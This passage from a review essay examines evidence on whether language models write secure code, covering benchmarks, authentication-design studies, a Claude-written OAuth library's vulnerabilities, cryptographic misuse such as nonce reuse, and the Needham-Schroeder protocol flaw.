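| PurpCodeRL | 88.9 | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 92.3 | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as an agent | 92.3 | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

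All four models did well on the questions. They scored highest on OWASP's rules, at 94% or more, and lowest on the C and C++ rules, where every model had the most trouble explaining why a violation causes harm. Their code scored much lower. Patir and colleagues subtracted secure-pass@1 (the same measure as func-sec@1) from the knowledge score and found a gap of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench.

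The first figure is hard to reproduce. Averaging the reported results over the nine combinations of model and method gives gaps of about 39 and 72 points. The original calculation may have weighted the combinations differently.

More importantly, the subtraction compares two different kinds of score. Many of the questions have only two answers, so someone who guessed would get about half of those right, whereas a BaxBench program has to pass every test. Even a model that applied its knowledge perfectly would show a gap. If it got each decision right 91% of the time, it would get ten in a row right only 39% of the time, and the 52-point difference would come entirely from the number of decisions.

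The agent's results also show that the gap isn't a fixed property of a model. On CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini scored 92.3 on the questions and, as an agent, wrote secure working code for 91.6% of the tasks. The gap had almost disappeared, although the model's knowledge was the same as before. On BaxBench, the gap was still about 50 points.

Models with higher knowledge scores tend to produce secure, working code on a larger share of tasks. Patir and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across ten models, the correlation was 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench, though the second could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.056). They also report a correlation of 0.75 across 18 combinations of model, method and benchmark, but those combinations contain only four different knowledge scores.

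Nine of the ten models scored between 88 and 92 on the questions, so small differences determine much of the ranking. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen2.5-14B scored almost the same, 90.5 and 90.6, but on BaxBench GPT-5-Nano wrote secure working programs for 34.9% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-14B for 3.8%. Knowledge of security rules can't explain that difference. General programming ability probably explains most of it, and may also explain part of the correlation.

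### Four ways for a working program to turn out

For each program that worked, Patir and colleagues compared the exploit's result with the verdict of their judge, which looks for recognised defences. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | The judge finds a recognised defence | The judge finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **The attack fails** | Principled success | Secure by other means |
| **The attack succeeds** | Compliant but vulnerable | Actuation failure |

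Principled success was the most common outcome. In one example, SafeCoder had to write code that looks up a user by name and password. Its code passed both to the database as separate parameters, the standard defence against injected commands, and the attack failed. Patir and colleagues found that models did best on weaknesses like this, which have one well-known defence.

The program that checked where the final path led was secure by other means, because this check blocked access to outside files. On BaxBench, the protection often came from the framework, which may clean up file paths or check permissions before the model's own code runs. The program is then secure partly because the framework's developers made a good decision years earlier.

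SafeCoder also generated the program that checked for valid UTF-8 but let line breaks through. That program was compliant but vulnerable, because it validated its input but checked the wrong property. A rule such as "validate all input" doesn't specify which characters are dangerous in a particular place.

In an actuation failure, the program contains no relevant defence. SafeCoder once put a user's text into a web page without escaping it. Escaping would have made the browser display the text instead of running it as code. Patir and colleagues say that the model knew about escaping but didn't recognise that it applied. This is plausible, given its score on the questions, but they didn't show the model that page and ask about it.

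Across the working programs, there were 1,100 cases of security by other means and 287 of compliance without security. The judge made mistakes, so some are probably misclassified. Still, only the programs that an attack broke can be examples of a model failing to use what it knew, and the compliant but vulnerable programs failed in a different way from those with no defence.

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, which lets researchers observe some of these failures. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that # and ? would make a prefix invalid. It then wrote a check that rejected only slashes and empty text, reviewed the draft and concluded that it was sufficient. An attacker could enter "evil.com#", and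 the request would go to evil.com because everything after the # would no longer count as part of the site's name.

Here, the model had stated the necessary fact a few paragraphs before it wrote the flawed check. It also missed the omission when it reviewed its own draft, so the example is evidence that recognising a flaw can be hard, as well as creating a secure system.

Han and colleagues tested six open models on 173 tasks. When a model's reasoning contained words such as "secure" or "vulnerable", it still produced working but insecure code in 5% to 61% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The words are a crude sign of attention to security, since a model can use them without considering the right attack.

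Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, found a similar mismatch in four much smaller models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models wrote C++ functions from published requirements documents and explained each step. When an explanation mentioned a check, the function contained no recognisable check at least half the time. The researchers searched the code for certain patterns to identify checks, so they may have missed some. Models this small are also a poor guide to the leading ones.

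### The case against the asymmetry

The comparison so far has favoured the reviewer, who only had to find one flaw. To establish that the clinic's site is safe, the reviewer would have to consider every page and every attack in the threat model, just as the designer did. Reading the code may even be harder than writing it, because the reviewer has to work out what the designer intended and which framework defaults are protecting the site. The designer's task would also be easier if it were limited to one secure page, so a fair comparison would make both people responsible for the whole system.

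Some researchers have argued that models are generally better at producing things than at understanding them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that a model may be able to generate good work without a matching ability to understand it. Its experiments used text and images, and the results varied by task. The models tested are now old, so the paper is more useful as a reminder that creating need not be the harder skill for a model, even if it usually is for a person.

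Later work on code gives some support to this. According to *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026), individual models correctly repaired about 70% of 59 known vulnerabilities and were much better at repairing vulnerabilities than at detecting them. Repairing code is a small form of creating it, but the models started with the information that the code had a flaw, which the clinic's brief leaves out.

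The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are a more serious challenge. On 80 small tasks, only 8% of the working programs it wrote were insecure. When it reviewed other models' programs at the setting described above, it missed about four fifths of the insecure ones. These results make it hard to argue that recognising a flaw is always easier than writing secure code. They don't prove that the model is better at writing secure code than at reviewing it, because the two figures come from different tasks and some tests enforced limits that no reviewer could have known. For a short function with a familiar danger, a strong model may write the safe version by default.

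Many of the failures in larger programs also have nothing to do with security. On BaxBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on its own failed to produce a secure, working program for about 66 of every 100 tasks. In 47 of those, the program didn't work, and in 18 it worked but failed a security test. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 87 and 9. A gap of 70 points between security knowledge and secure code therefore comes mostly from programs that don't work.

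This objection is weaker for newer models. On BaxBench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed slightly more tasks because its code was vulnerable than because it didn't work. In Endor Labs' tests on existing projects, Claude Fable 5.1 failed almost four times as many tasks because of vulnerabilities as because of code that didn't work. As models get better at writing working software, vulnerabilities account for a larger share of their failures.

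The remaining claim is that finding one flaw is easier for a model than avoiding all of them. A model asked about the security of an insecure program can often find something wrong with it, sometimes even when the model wrote the code. It is less likely to build a whole system with no exploitable flaw from a brief that never mentions security, because it has to identify every danger unprompted and handle each one correctly. The evidence doesn't show that models are better at judging whether a system is secure than at building a secure one. On the clinic's site, a model's warning about the print view would be worth investigating, but its assurance that the other 29 pages were safe would be much less reliable.

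## Authentication designs under expert review

A login system is a good test of whether a model can get a whole design right, because experts largely agree on what it should contain, and a request like the clinic's mentions none of those things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues turned them into a list of requirements and tested coding assistants against it in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026).

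### The parts of a login system

Slow hashing protects passwords after a thief copies the database, but only if the site also adds a salt, a random value mixed into each password before hashing. Suppose the clinic has 5,000 patients and the thief has a list of a million likely passwords. Without salts, the thief needs only a million hash calculations, because each result can be compared with every stored hash. If each patient has a different salt, the thief has to hash the whole list again for each patient, which takes five billion calculations. At a tenth of a second each, these would take one processor about 16 years. With a fast hash such as SHA-256, hardware that computes a billion hashes a second would finish in five seconds.

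An attacker without the database has to guess passwords at the login page. Rate limits slow the guessing, and a lockout stops it after a set number of failures. Singh and colleagues' list gives 100 consecutive failures as an example maximum. A hundred guesses are enough to find a password like "123456", so the site should also reject any password on a blocklist of common and stolen ones. This also helps against credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. The list requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone, or 8 with a second factor. It rules out forced password changes and requirements to mix letters, digits and symbols. Login errors should not reveal whether an account exists, because "wrong password" confirms to a stranger that the person is a patient.

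Once a patient has logged in, an attacker can try to take over the session instead. In session fixation, the attacker plants a session token in the patient's browser, waits for the patient to log in, and then uses the same token. A site prevents this by issuing a new token at login. Settings on the cookie that holds the token help against other attacks. HttpOnly keeps scripts, including any an attacker plants in a page, from reading the cookie. Secure keeps the browser from sending it over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the same network could copy it. SameSite restricts when the browser attaches it to requests that other websites trigger, which blocks many forged requests. A secret value in each form also helps prevent forgery, because a hostile page can't read it. An expiry time limits how long a stolen token works.

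A second factor, such as a one-time code from a phone app, protects patients whose passwords an attacker knows. A fake login page can still collect the code and relay it immediately, so sites that need high confidence in a user's identity must offer at least one method that resists phishing. Account recovery needs as much care as login, because an attacker who can reset a password doesn't need the old one. Singh and colleagues' list forbids password hints and personal questions, and allows recovery codes or a repeated identity check.

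### Five assistants and four prompts

Singh and colleagues asked four AI coding tools to build a small web application in Flask, a Python framework, with a landing page, registration, login, and a dashboard for logged-in users. The tools were Google Antigravity (running Gemini 3.1 Pro), Cursor, OpenAI Codex (GPT 5.3) and GitHub Copilot. The researchers ran Copilot with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and counted it as two assistants.

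The basic prompt asked for something simple and "production-ready" without mentioning security. The secure prompt added the word "secure", and the NIST prompt added the list of requirements as well. In the last phase, reprompting, the assistant had to check its existing code against the list, report which requirements the code met, partly met or missed, and then complete the implementation.

The researchers read the code by hand and attacked the running programs. The table covers ten of the controls they checked and shows how many of the five assistants included each one.

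| Control | Basic | Secure | NIST list | Reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised database queries | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong password hashing | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Vague login errors | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| HttpOnly cookie | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum session length | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| SameSite cookie | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Protection against forged requests | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Account lockout | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
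| Logout after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Header restricting which scripts may run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

By default, every program prevented SQL injection. Singh and colleagues had banned the usual libraries that write queries for the programmer, to see whether the models would prevent it themselves. With the basic prompt, only Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 produced weak password hashing, using a plain SHA hash. None of the five programs had lockouts or inactivity limits. Rate limits were often missing, and password blocklists became more common only with the NIST list.

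Antigravity and Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 didn't add protection against forged requests in any phase, and those two and Cursor never added the header that restricts scripts. Neither control is on the NIST list. The HttpOnly and SameSite cookie settings are, and all five assistants adopted them once they had the list. All five set SameSite to a value that stops browsers from attaching the cookie to a form submitted from another site, which makes the missing protection against forged requests somewhat less serious.

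Singh and colleagues argue that a good model can also generalise from the NIST list to controls that aren't on it. Their main example is Copilot with Sonnet 4.6, but in their results it added protection against forged requests with the basic prompt and the script header with the secure prompt, both before it was given the list. Codex is a better example because it added both controls only after it was given the list.

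They also conclude that reprompting is "strictly required" for a comprehensive design, but the results for the ten controls give little support for this. The assistants included 20 out of a possible 50 with the basic prompt, 26 with the secure one, 43 with the NIST list and 45 after reprompting. Most of the gain came from the NIST list, which told the assistants what to build. After reprompting, Cursor's program no longer had the cleaned-up error messages it had with the NIST prompt. The matrix has one program for each assistant and prompt, 20 in all, so the difference of two between the NIST list and reprompting could easily be chance.

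The NIST list even loosened one setting: Copilot with Sonnet 4.6 limited sessions to seven days with the basic prompt, 24 hours with the secure prompt, and 30 days with the list. The list recommends a new login every 30 days at its lowest level of assurance and requires one every 24 hours at the next level. The assistant probably picked the lowest, which may be fine for a hobby site, but medical records would justify the higher level. Choosing between them requires a threat model, and the assistant had been told only that this was "a small web app". It did keep a 30-minute inactivity limit, which would protect a patient who walks away from a library computer.

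### When the checklist is wrong

An expert would question several of the marks. Singh and colleagues describe missing "explicit salt generation" as a persistent weakness of Antigravity and Cursor. But Antigravity mostly used the hashing function in Werkzeug, a library that Flask builds on, and that function adds a random salt automatically. Flask also marks its session cookies HttpOnly by default, so the four programs that failed on this point may have left that setting unchanged.

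Every program passed the check for clearing the session at logout, but the programs may still have been vulnerable to stolen cookies. Flask's built-in sessions keep their data in the browser's cookie, with no copy on the server. If the programs used these sessions, as small Flask applications usually do, logging out deletes the patient's cookie, but a copy stolen earlier keeps working until it expires.

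The attack tests have problems too. One test copied a logged-in user's cookie into another browser and counted the program as vulnerable if the dashboard opened. Most websites would fail this test, because the server uses the cookie to recognise the user. The published procedure for forged requests targets a password-change page, which none of the prompts asked for. The password-guessing test is more convincing, because it sent a list of passwords to the real login page and checked whether anything stopped it.

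About a year earlier, Dora, Lunkad and colleagues used a similar checklist in *The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code* (2025). They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 to write an online shop's login system in PHP. Their prompts asked for security and "industry-standard" practices, so their results should be compared with those from Singh and colleagues' secure prompt.

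The two studies had very similar results. In each, all five programs used parameterised queries and three set the HttpOnly and SameSite flags. Lockouts, protection against forged requests and inactivity limits each appeared in only one program per study. In both studies, the only program whose login error messages revealed too much came from a Gemini model. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, since each study had only five programs and the programming languages differed. But the results show no sign that newer models write much more secure programs when asked for security in general terms.

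Claude 3.5 Sonnet's program was the only one of the five with protection against forged requests and with email verification, but Dora and colleagues found no password hashing in it. The programs by DeepSeek and Gemini let users enter text that a browser would run as a script. None of the five offered a second authentication factor, an omission that Dora and colleagues rate as a very high risk.

Their checklist gives credit for forced password changes and for rules requiring a mix of characters, even though they mention that NIST discourages both. A program that followed NIST would lose points. Both studies also mark a program down for having no CORS policy, which Dora and colleagues say leaves a site open to unauthorised access from other sites. CORS settings relax a browser rule that stops one website from reading another's replies, so a site that doesn't need this sharing is safer without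 them.

### Password storage by models and by people

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven older tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on 81 short Python tasks. Eight tasks concerned stored passwords, and seven concerned functions that should require a login. The researchers used CodeQL to find some types of weakness and GPT-4o to find others, then checked the findings by hand.

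The reviewers counted 210 cases of badly protected credentials in the 567 programs, mostly passwords stored or compared as plain text. The eight password tasks produced only 56 programs, and all eight prompts mentioned hashing, so many of the cases probably came from other tasks. In one of those tasks, writing a page where users change their email address, Perplexity's code compared the password with a plain-text copy in the database. The prompt said to check the password but didn't say how to store it.

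Many programs that did hash passwords left out the salt unless the prompt asked for one, and many used SHA-256, which is too fast for hashing passwords. Morkonda and colleagues also found 82 credentials written directly into the code. Often the credential was the key that a Flask application uses to sign its session cookies, so anyone who saw the code could forge a cookie and log in as another user. They found only 16 cases of missing authentication. GPT-4o was used to detect that weakness and badly protected credentials, so both counts depend on its accuracy.

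Human developers have made the same mistake. In password-storage experiments that Naiakshina and colleagues ran in 2017 and 2019, many developers stored passwords securely only when told to. The assistants that Singh and colleagues tested did better at this, since four of the five used a strong hash without any request for security. They behaved more like those developers on lockouts and inactivity limits, which none of them added without being asked.

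More general comparisons have had mixed results. Morkonda and colleagues cite one experiment in which developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, and another that found no significant difference. The second used low-level tasks in C, which have little in common with building a login page. A third study compared code written entirely by models with code written by people and found them about equally secure.

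### A library reviewed line by line

In early 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released an OAuth library that Claude had largely written. OAuth lets an application act for a user without receiving the user's password. For example, a patient could use it to let a fitness app read her test results on her clinic's site. The app would send her to the clinic's site to log in and approve the request, and the clinic's site would send her browser back to the app with a short-lived code. The app would then exchange the code for an access token.

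According to the library's documentation, "every line was thoroughly reviewed and cross-referenced with relevant RFCs" (the documents that define internet standards) by security experts who already knew those RFCs. This is far more scrutiny than the clinic's site would get. Even so, within a few months Cloudflare had to fix two flaws in how the library implemented OAuth's own security checks.

The first concerned the address where the server sends the code. The server must check that this address belongs to the app, or an attacker can substitute another one and receive the code. The library checked the address when the app exchanged the code, but not at the earlier and more important step, when the user approves the request. According to *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker who lured a user to a malicious page could potentially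 steal the user's credentials and impersonate them. The attack worked only on sites that automatically approve apps the user has approved before, but many sites do this.

According to the entry, the library's author, Cloudflare engineer Kenton Varda, knew about this requirement and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code; "he knew what he was doing but flubbed it". Reading every line is a poor way to catch a missing check, because no line contains the mistake. Comparing the code with each requirement in the standard should work better. The reviewers had supposedly done that too, but they still missed one of the best-known requirements in OAuth.

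The second flaw affected PKCE, an extra check in which the app commits to a secret at the start and reveals it when exchanging the code, so that a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) explains that the library included this check but an attacker could make the library skip it. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw moderate, at 5.3 out of 10. stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider*, a page that tracks reported vulnerabilities, gives it 9.8. The lower score seems more reasonable, since PKCE is a second line of defence. stack.watch had recorded no new flaws in the library by about the middle of 2026.

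An OAuth specialist from outside Cloudflare later skimmed the code and found more to criticise. The tests covered basic functions but few of the standard's explicit requirements, and the library supported a login method that the new version of OAuth had dropped. The specialist also objected to very permissive CORS settings, which a human had chosen. Varda defended them, saying that the affected pages don't rely on cookies, so another website can't misuse a visitor's login.

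The specialist's most serious complaint was that the library's random tokens were slightly biased. To pick each character, the code took a random byte, which has 256 possible values, divided it by 62, the number of available characters, and used the remainder. Since 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, eight of the characters come up five times in 256 and the other 54 only four times. This is a common beginner's error, but it removes less than 0.005 of the nearly 6 bits of randomness in each character. The specialist agreed that nobody could exploit it, and Varda said he had noticed it and left it alone for that reason.

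A more dangerous error never reached users. Varda wanted the library to encrypt the data attached to each token, so that someone who stole the database couldn't read it. The library already stored a hash of each token t as an identifier. Claude used the same hash to protect the encryption key:

$$\text{identifier} = H(t) \qquad\qquad \text{protecting key} = H(t)$$

A thief would have found what was needed to unlock the data stored right beside it. Varda noticed this and asked for a different calculation. Claude proposed one with 100,000 rounds, which makes sense for passwords that people can guess but wastes time on long random tokens. He then told it to use HMAC, a keyed form of hashing, with a fixed value c:

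$$\text{protecting key} = \text{HMAC}(c, t)$$

Nobody can work this out from H(t) without knowing the token. The result depended heavily on the reviewer, because Claude's first version would have passed any ordinary functional test.

Human engineers make all of these errors too. Varda thought that an average engineer could have made most of the mistakes he saw from Claude. The specialist had worked on a human-written OAuth product that had hundreds of security bugs despite extensive testing and expert review. The biggest difference was speed. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), Varda says the library took him a few days and estimates that it would have taken weeks or months by hand. He also calls it "a pretty ideal use case", because the standard, the platform and the interface were all well defined. The clinic's brief defines none of these, and a clinic manager would probably not notice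 a reused hash.

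## Cryptography in model-written systems

When Claude reused a hash in Cloudflare's library, each operation was sound, but Claude combined them incorrectly. Cryptographic work involves three jobs. The easiest is calling a library correctly, for example to encrypt a patient's record. Composing primitives (basic building blocks such as ciphers, hashes and signatures) into a scheme that protects a whole system is harder, and inventing a new protocol or algorithm is hardest. Whoever builds the clinic's site has to call libraries and will probably compose a scheme without noticing, but should leave invention to specialists. Most measurements of language models' cryptographic work concern library calls.

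### Encryption that passes its tests

This Python program encrypts the clinic's records with AES-GCM, a standard method, using a respected library:

```python
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

NONCE = b"clinic-notes"

def encrypt(key, record):
    return AESGCM(key).encrypt(NONCE, record, None)

def decrypt(key, data):
    return AESGCM(key).decrypt(NONCE, data, None)
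```

A test that encrypts a record, decrypts it and compares the result with the original will pass every time. The trouble is the fixed nonce. A nonce is a "number used once", and AES-GCM needs a different one for every message under the same key. The cipher turns the key and the nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, S, and combines S with the text using ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Combining with the same bits twice restores the original. Since the nonce here never changes, any two records m₁ and m₂ get the same S:

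$$c_1 = m_1 \oplus S, \qquad c_2 = m_2 \oplus S \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_2 = c_1 \oplus c_2 \oplus m_1$$

If the nonce is fixed, a patient who gets hold of an old backup can use what she knows of her own record to read anyone else's, up to the length of her own, without the key. AES-GCM also attaches a tag to each message to expose tampering, but Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, explain that an attacker can use repeated nonces to recover the key used to create the tags and forge messages.

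The functional test misses all this because decryption undoes encryption whatever the nonce n is:

$$D(k, n, E(k, n, m)) = m \quad \text{for every } n$$

A safe program could have produced any one of these ciphertexts by chance, so the weakness appears only when someone compares two of them. A tester who knew about nonces could encrypt the same record twice and check that the results differ, but a program that counts its nonces up from zero and resets the count whenever the server restarts would still pass.

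Leaving out the tag causes a different problem. Suppose the program picks a fresh nonce each time but uses a plain stream cipher with no integrity check. The words "negative" and "positive" have the same number of letters, so anyone who can write to the database, and knows what a test result says and where it sits in the record, can reverse it without the key:

$$c' = c \oplus \text{“negative”} \oplus \text{“positive”}$$

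The site would decrypt the altered record without an error, and the patient would read that her test was positive.

### How often models misuse the libraries

Researchers mostly look for flaws like these by inspecting the code, so their figures depend on who or what does the inspecting. CIPHER, the test whose judge has to cite lines of code, has 150 small Python tasks, each worded in three ways, with one version steering the model towards a particular flaw, one neutral, and one asking for security. Elsayed and colleagues asked for Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt with either of two modern ciphers. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) used 12 kinds of Java task, such as deriving a key from a password or checking a server's certificate. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models rewrite single functions from real Java projects.

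| Study | Models | Result | Detector | Known errors of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models with 7 billion parameters | Flaws in 56% to 89% of each model's 2,250 programs | GPT-4o as judge | Recall of 85% and kappa of 0.77 against experts, on 210 programs |
| Elsayed and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Coder | Flaws in 57% of the 56 programs that compiled | Their own pattern-matching tool | Found 14 of 18 known flaws in a trial, with no false alarms |
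| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Llama-3.3-70B | Misuse in 36.6% of GPT-5.5's 1,019 valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's 973 | The tool CryptoGuard, plus one researcher who read every valid program | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B | No secure, working code on 18 cryptography and web tasks at the first attempt | CodeQL, then a panel of language models | About 18% of confirmed alarms were false, and nobody counted what CodeQL missed |

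The CIPHER paper's range of 56% to 89% pools all three wordings, including the one that steers the model towards a flaw, although the paper describes the range as holding even under explicit requests for security. With only the wording that asks for security, the range is similar, at 51% to 88%. Asking for security also made little difference to the average across the seven models, which was 74.2% with the neutral wording and 71.7% with the secure one. The request often removed the flaw it was aimed at but left others in place.

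CIPHER's ranking is harder to believe. Qwen2.5 Coder, a small open model, has the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest, with an average of 1.46 flaws per program. The test never runs the programs, so a short one that barely does the job may give the judge less to flag. The judge's list also mixes serious and minor flaws. It includes accepting any server's certificate, which lets attackers impersonate the server, and keeping a password in memory longer than necessary, a minor fault that is difficult to avoid in Python. An 89% rate therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could break 89% of the programs.

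The Rust figure requires even more caution. All 32 flagged programs used `unwrap()`, a shortcut that makes a program stop when an operation fails. An attacker could crash such a program by sending it a malformed message. This would be a nuisance on the clinic's server but wouldn't reveal anyone's records. Only two of the 56 programs had a critical flaw. One encrypted two messages with the same nonce, and the other had the key written into the code. Elsayed and colleagues describe nonce reuse as the most common vulnerability in their study, though their tool found it only once.

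The programs were also generated at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers to the same prompt nearly identical. The ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and prompt are therefore closer to one result than to ten, and there were only 24 combinations.

Of the 240 programs, 184 didn't compile, often because they called functions that don't exist. When the prompt made the models first explain how to generate keys and nonces safely, only 4 of 60 programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 for the plainest prompt. But compile errors are less worrying than flaws a compiler doesn't detect, such as a repeated nonce, because a coding agent would see the compiler's message and try again.

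The Java study is the best guide to current models because it tested GPT-5.5, the most recent model in the table. But Lu and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning and gave it one attempt with no feedback. GPT-5.5's mistakes were concentrated in deriving keys, storing keys and opening secure connections, and it made none in digital signatures, public-key encryption or random numbers. Llama misused the library in every valid program for six of the 12 kinds of task, including ordinary encryption.

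Some of the misuse may come from the assignment. Each answer had to be one self-contained program that tests itself, and such a program needs a password. The easy way to supply one is to write it into the code, which counts as misuse. A developer might replace that password before the program is used with patients, but might also forget to.

Lu and colleagues also gave the models written guidance. They collected 2,954 passages from manuals, security guides, code examples and lists of common mistakes, and used a search tool to add the five most relevant passages to each prompt. With the three search tools that matched passages by meaning, GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell from 36.6% to between 6% and 14%, and Llama's fell from 58.5% to between 26% and 30%. A plain instruction to write secure, modern code lowered GPT-5.5's rate to about 18%, but Llama's only to about 53%.

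When GPT-5.5 was given only descriptions of common mistakes, the researchers found no cryptographic misuse in 1,016 valid programs. The descriptions came from the same list the researchers used to assess the programs, so the model had been told which mistakes they would check for. It is still useful that the model could avoid the listed mistakes, since a developer could give it the same list.

The zero in RealSec-bench is probably the weakest evidence, although it looks like the worst result. Wang and colleagues describe it as a systematic failure in cryptography, but about seven of the 18 tasks involve missing protection against forged web requests, which has little to do with ciphers. About seven others involve outdated algorithms. With so few tasks, a model that succeeded 15% of the time would still score zero in about one run in twenty. When the models had more attempts, one model solved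 one task.

Some of the tasks may also have been impossible to solve securely. Each function came from a project with a suspected weakness, and a correct answer had to pass that project's existing tests. If those tests check for the output of an outdated hash such as MD5, a program has to use that hash to pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on seven of the 18 tasks, and none of those solutions counted as secure.

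People also often misuse cryptography. Elsayed and colleagues cite an older study in which 88% of 11,748 Android applications misused at least one cryptographic function. A whole application contains far more code than a test program, so the percentages for people and models aren't comparable. But models learn from public code, and much of the public code that calls cryptographic libraries does so incorrectly.

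### When every call is correct

Suppose someone fixes the clinic's program so that it generates a new random nonce for each record and stores it beside the ciphertext. Every library call is now correct, but an employee who can write to the database could still swap two patients' encrypted records. Both would decrypt without an error, and each patient would see the other's file.

The library can detect this if the program replaces `None` with associated data, which the library doesn't encrypt but does include when it calculates the tag. If the associated data is the record number, a record that someone has moved to another patient's row will fail to decrypt. The employee could still replace a record with last month's version of the same record, so the designer might add a version number. The current version number then has to be stored somewhere that the employee can't change. The designer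 therefore has to decide who may write to which database, which the encryption library's manual can't settle.

The evidence on how well models do this is thin. In CIPHER, models told to avoid one flaw often produced code with another, such as encryption that used a proper nonce but had no integrity check. The paper tentatively suggests that models satisfy the constraint in the prompt without enforcing the properties the whole program needs. That would fit Cloudflare's reused hash, but nobody has tested the idea directly, and CIPHER's tasks are too small to need much of a cryptographic scheme.

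Combining primitives safely also calls for proofs, since cryptographers usually justify a scheme by showing that anyone who broke it could also break one of its parts. *AICrypto* (2025) found that models answered nearly all of its multiple-choice questions correctly but struggled with its proofs and practical challenges. The finding about proofs is now out of date, as Claude's recent work on lattices demonstrates. Proving a stated theorem is still only part of the job, because the designer also has to decide which theorem to prove.

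### Protocols, and a flaw that lasted 17 years

A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, such as the steps by which a patient's phone and the clinic's server verify each other's identity. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published one so simple that it looks correct. Below, A is a patient called Alice, C is the clinic, and {…}_K marks contents that only the owner of key K can read. N_A and N_C are random numbers that Alice and the clinic have just generated.

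$$
\begin{aligned}
A \to C &: \{N_A, A\}_{K_C}\\
C \to A &: \{N_A, N_C\}_{K_A}\\
A \to C &: \{N_C\}_{K_C}
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the clinic could have read N_A, so when the number comes back, Alice concludes that she has reached the clinic. The clinic reasons the same way about N_C.

Gavin Lowe found the flaw in 1995. Suppose Alice uses the same protocol to contact a dishonest pharmacy, P:

$$
\begin{aligned}
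A \to P &: \{N_A, A\}_{K_P}\\
P \to C &: \{N_A, A\}_{K_C}\\
C \to P \to A &: \{N_A, N_C\}_{K_A}\\
A \to P &: \{N_C\}_{K_P}\\
P \to C &: \{N_C\}_{K_C}
\end{aligned}
$$

The pharmacy re-encrypts Alice's greeting and sends it to the clinic. It can't read the clinic's reply, so it forwards the reply to Alice, who assumes it came from the pharmacy. She decrypts N_C and sends it back to the pharmacy, which uses it to convince the clinic that it is Alice. The attack doesn't break the encryption, and the attacker is a legitimate user, like the other patients on the clinic's site. Adding the clinic's name to the second message prevents the attack, because Alice can then see that the reply didn't come from the pharmacy.

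Specialists missed this flaw in a three-message protocol for 17 years. A model-designed protocol that passed expert review would therefore deserve only moderate trust. Finding a flaw in one would not prove that models are worse than people at designing protocols.

Lowe later used a program that searches through possible exchanges to find the attack automatically and check the repair. Tamarin, a modern tool of this kind, assumes an attacker who controls the whole network but can't break the encryption, and looks for any sequence of messages that defeats a stated goal. A natural test of design ability would be to have a model write a protocol from a brief, then have Tamarin or a panel of cryptographers look for attacks.

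Studies like that are very hard to find. Published work mostly gives the model somebody else's protocol:

- Curaba, D’Ambrosi and colleagues (2024) had models look for vulnerabilities in new, deliberately flawed protocols with Tamarin's help.
- *MASTA* (2026) uses several agents to turn a written description of a protocol into a model that Tamarin can check.
- *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) adds an intermediate version for a person to review, because generating Tamarin code directly from a description "remains unreliable".
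- *CrypFormBench* (2026) tests how well models analyse cryptographic schemes formally.

The unreliable translation would also be a problem for a design test, because Tamarin would check the wrong protocol if the formal version differed from the one the model described. The stated goals matter just as much. One could prove that outsiders never learn N_C in Needham and Schroeder's protocol as long as all participants are honest, but that proof would not cover the pharmacy.

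People are using language models to write cryptography papers. The board of IACR, the main association of academic cryptographers, discussed the problem in late 2025. Editors of its online archive had rejected half of the latest round of submissions as AI-generated. They rejected those papers because of how they were produced, so the figure doesn't measure how many contained a sound new design.

### Breaking a signature scheme

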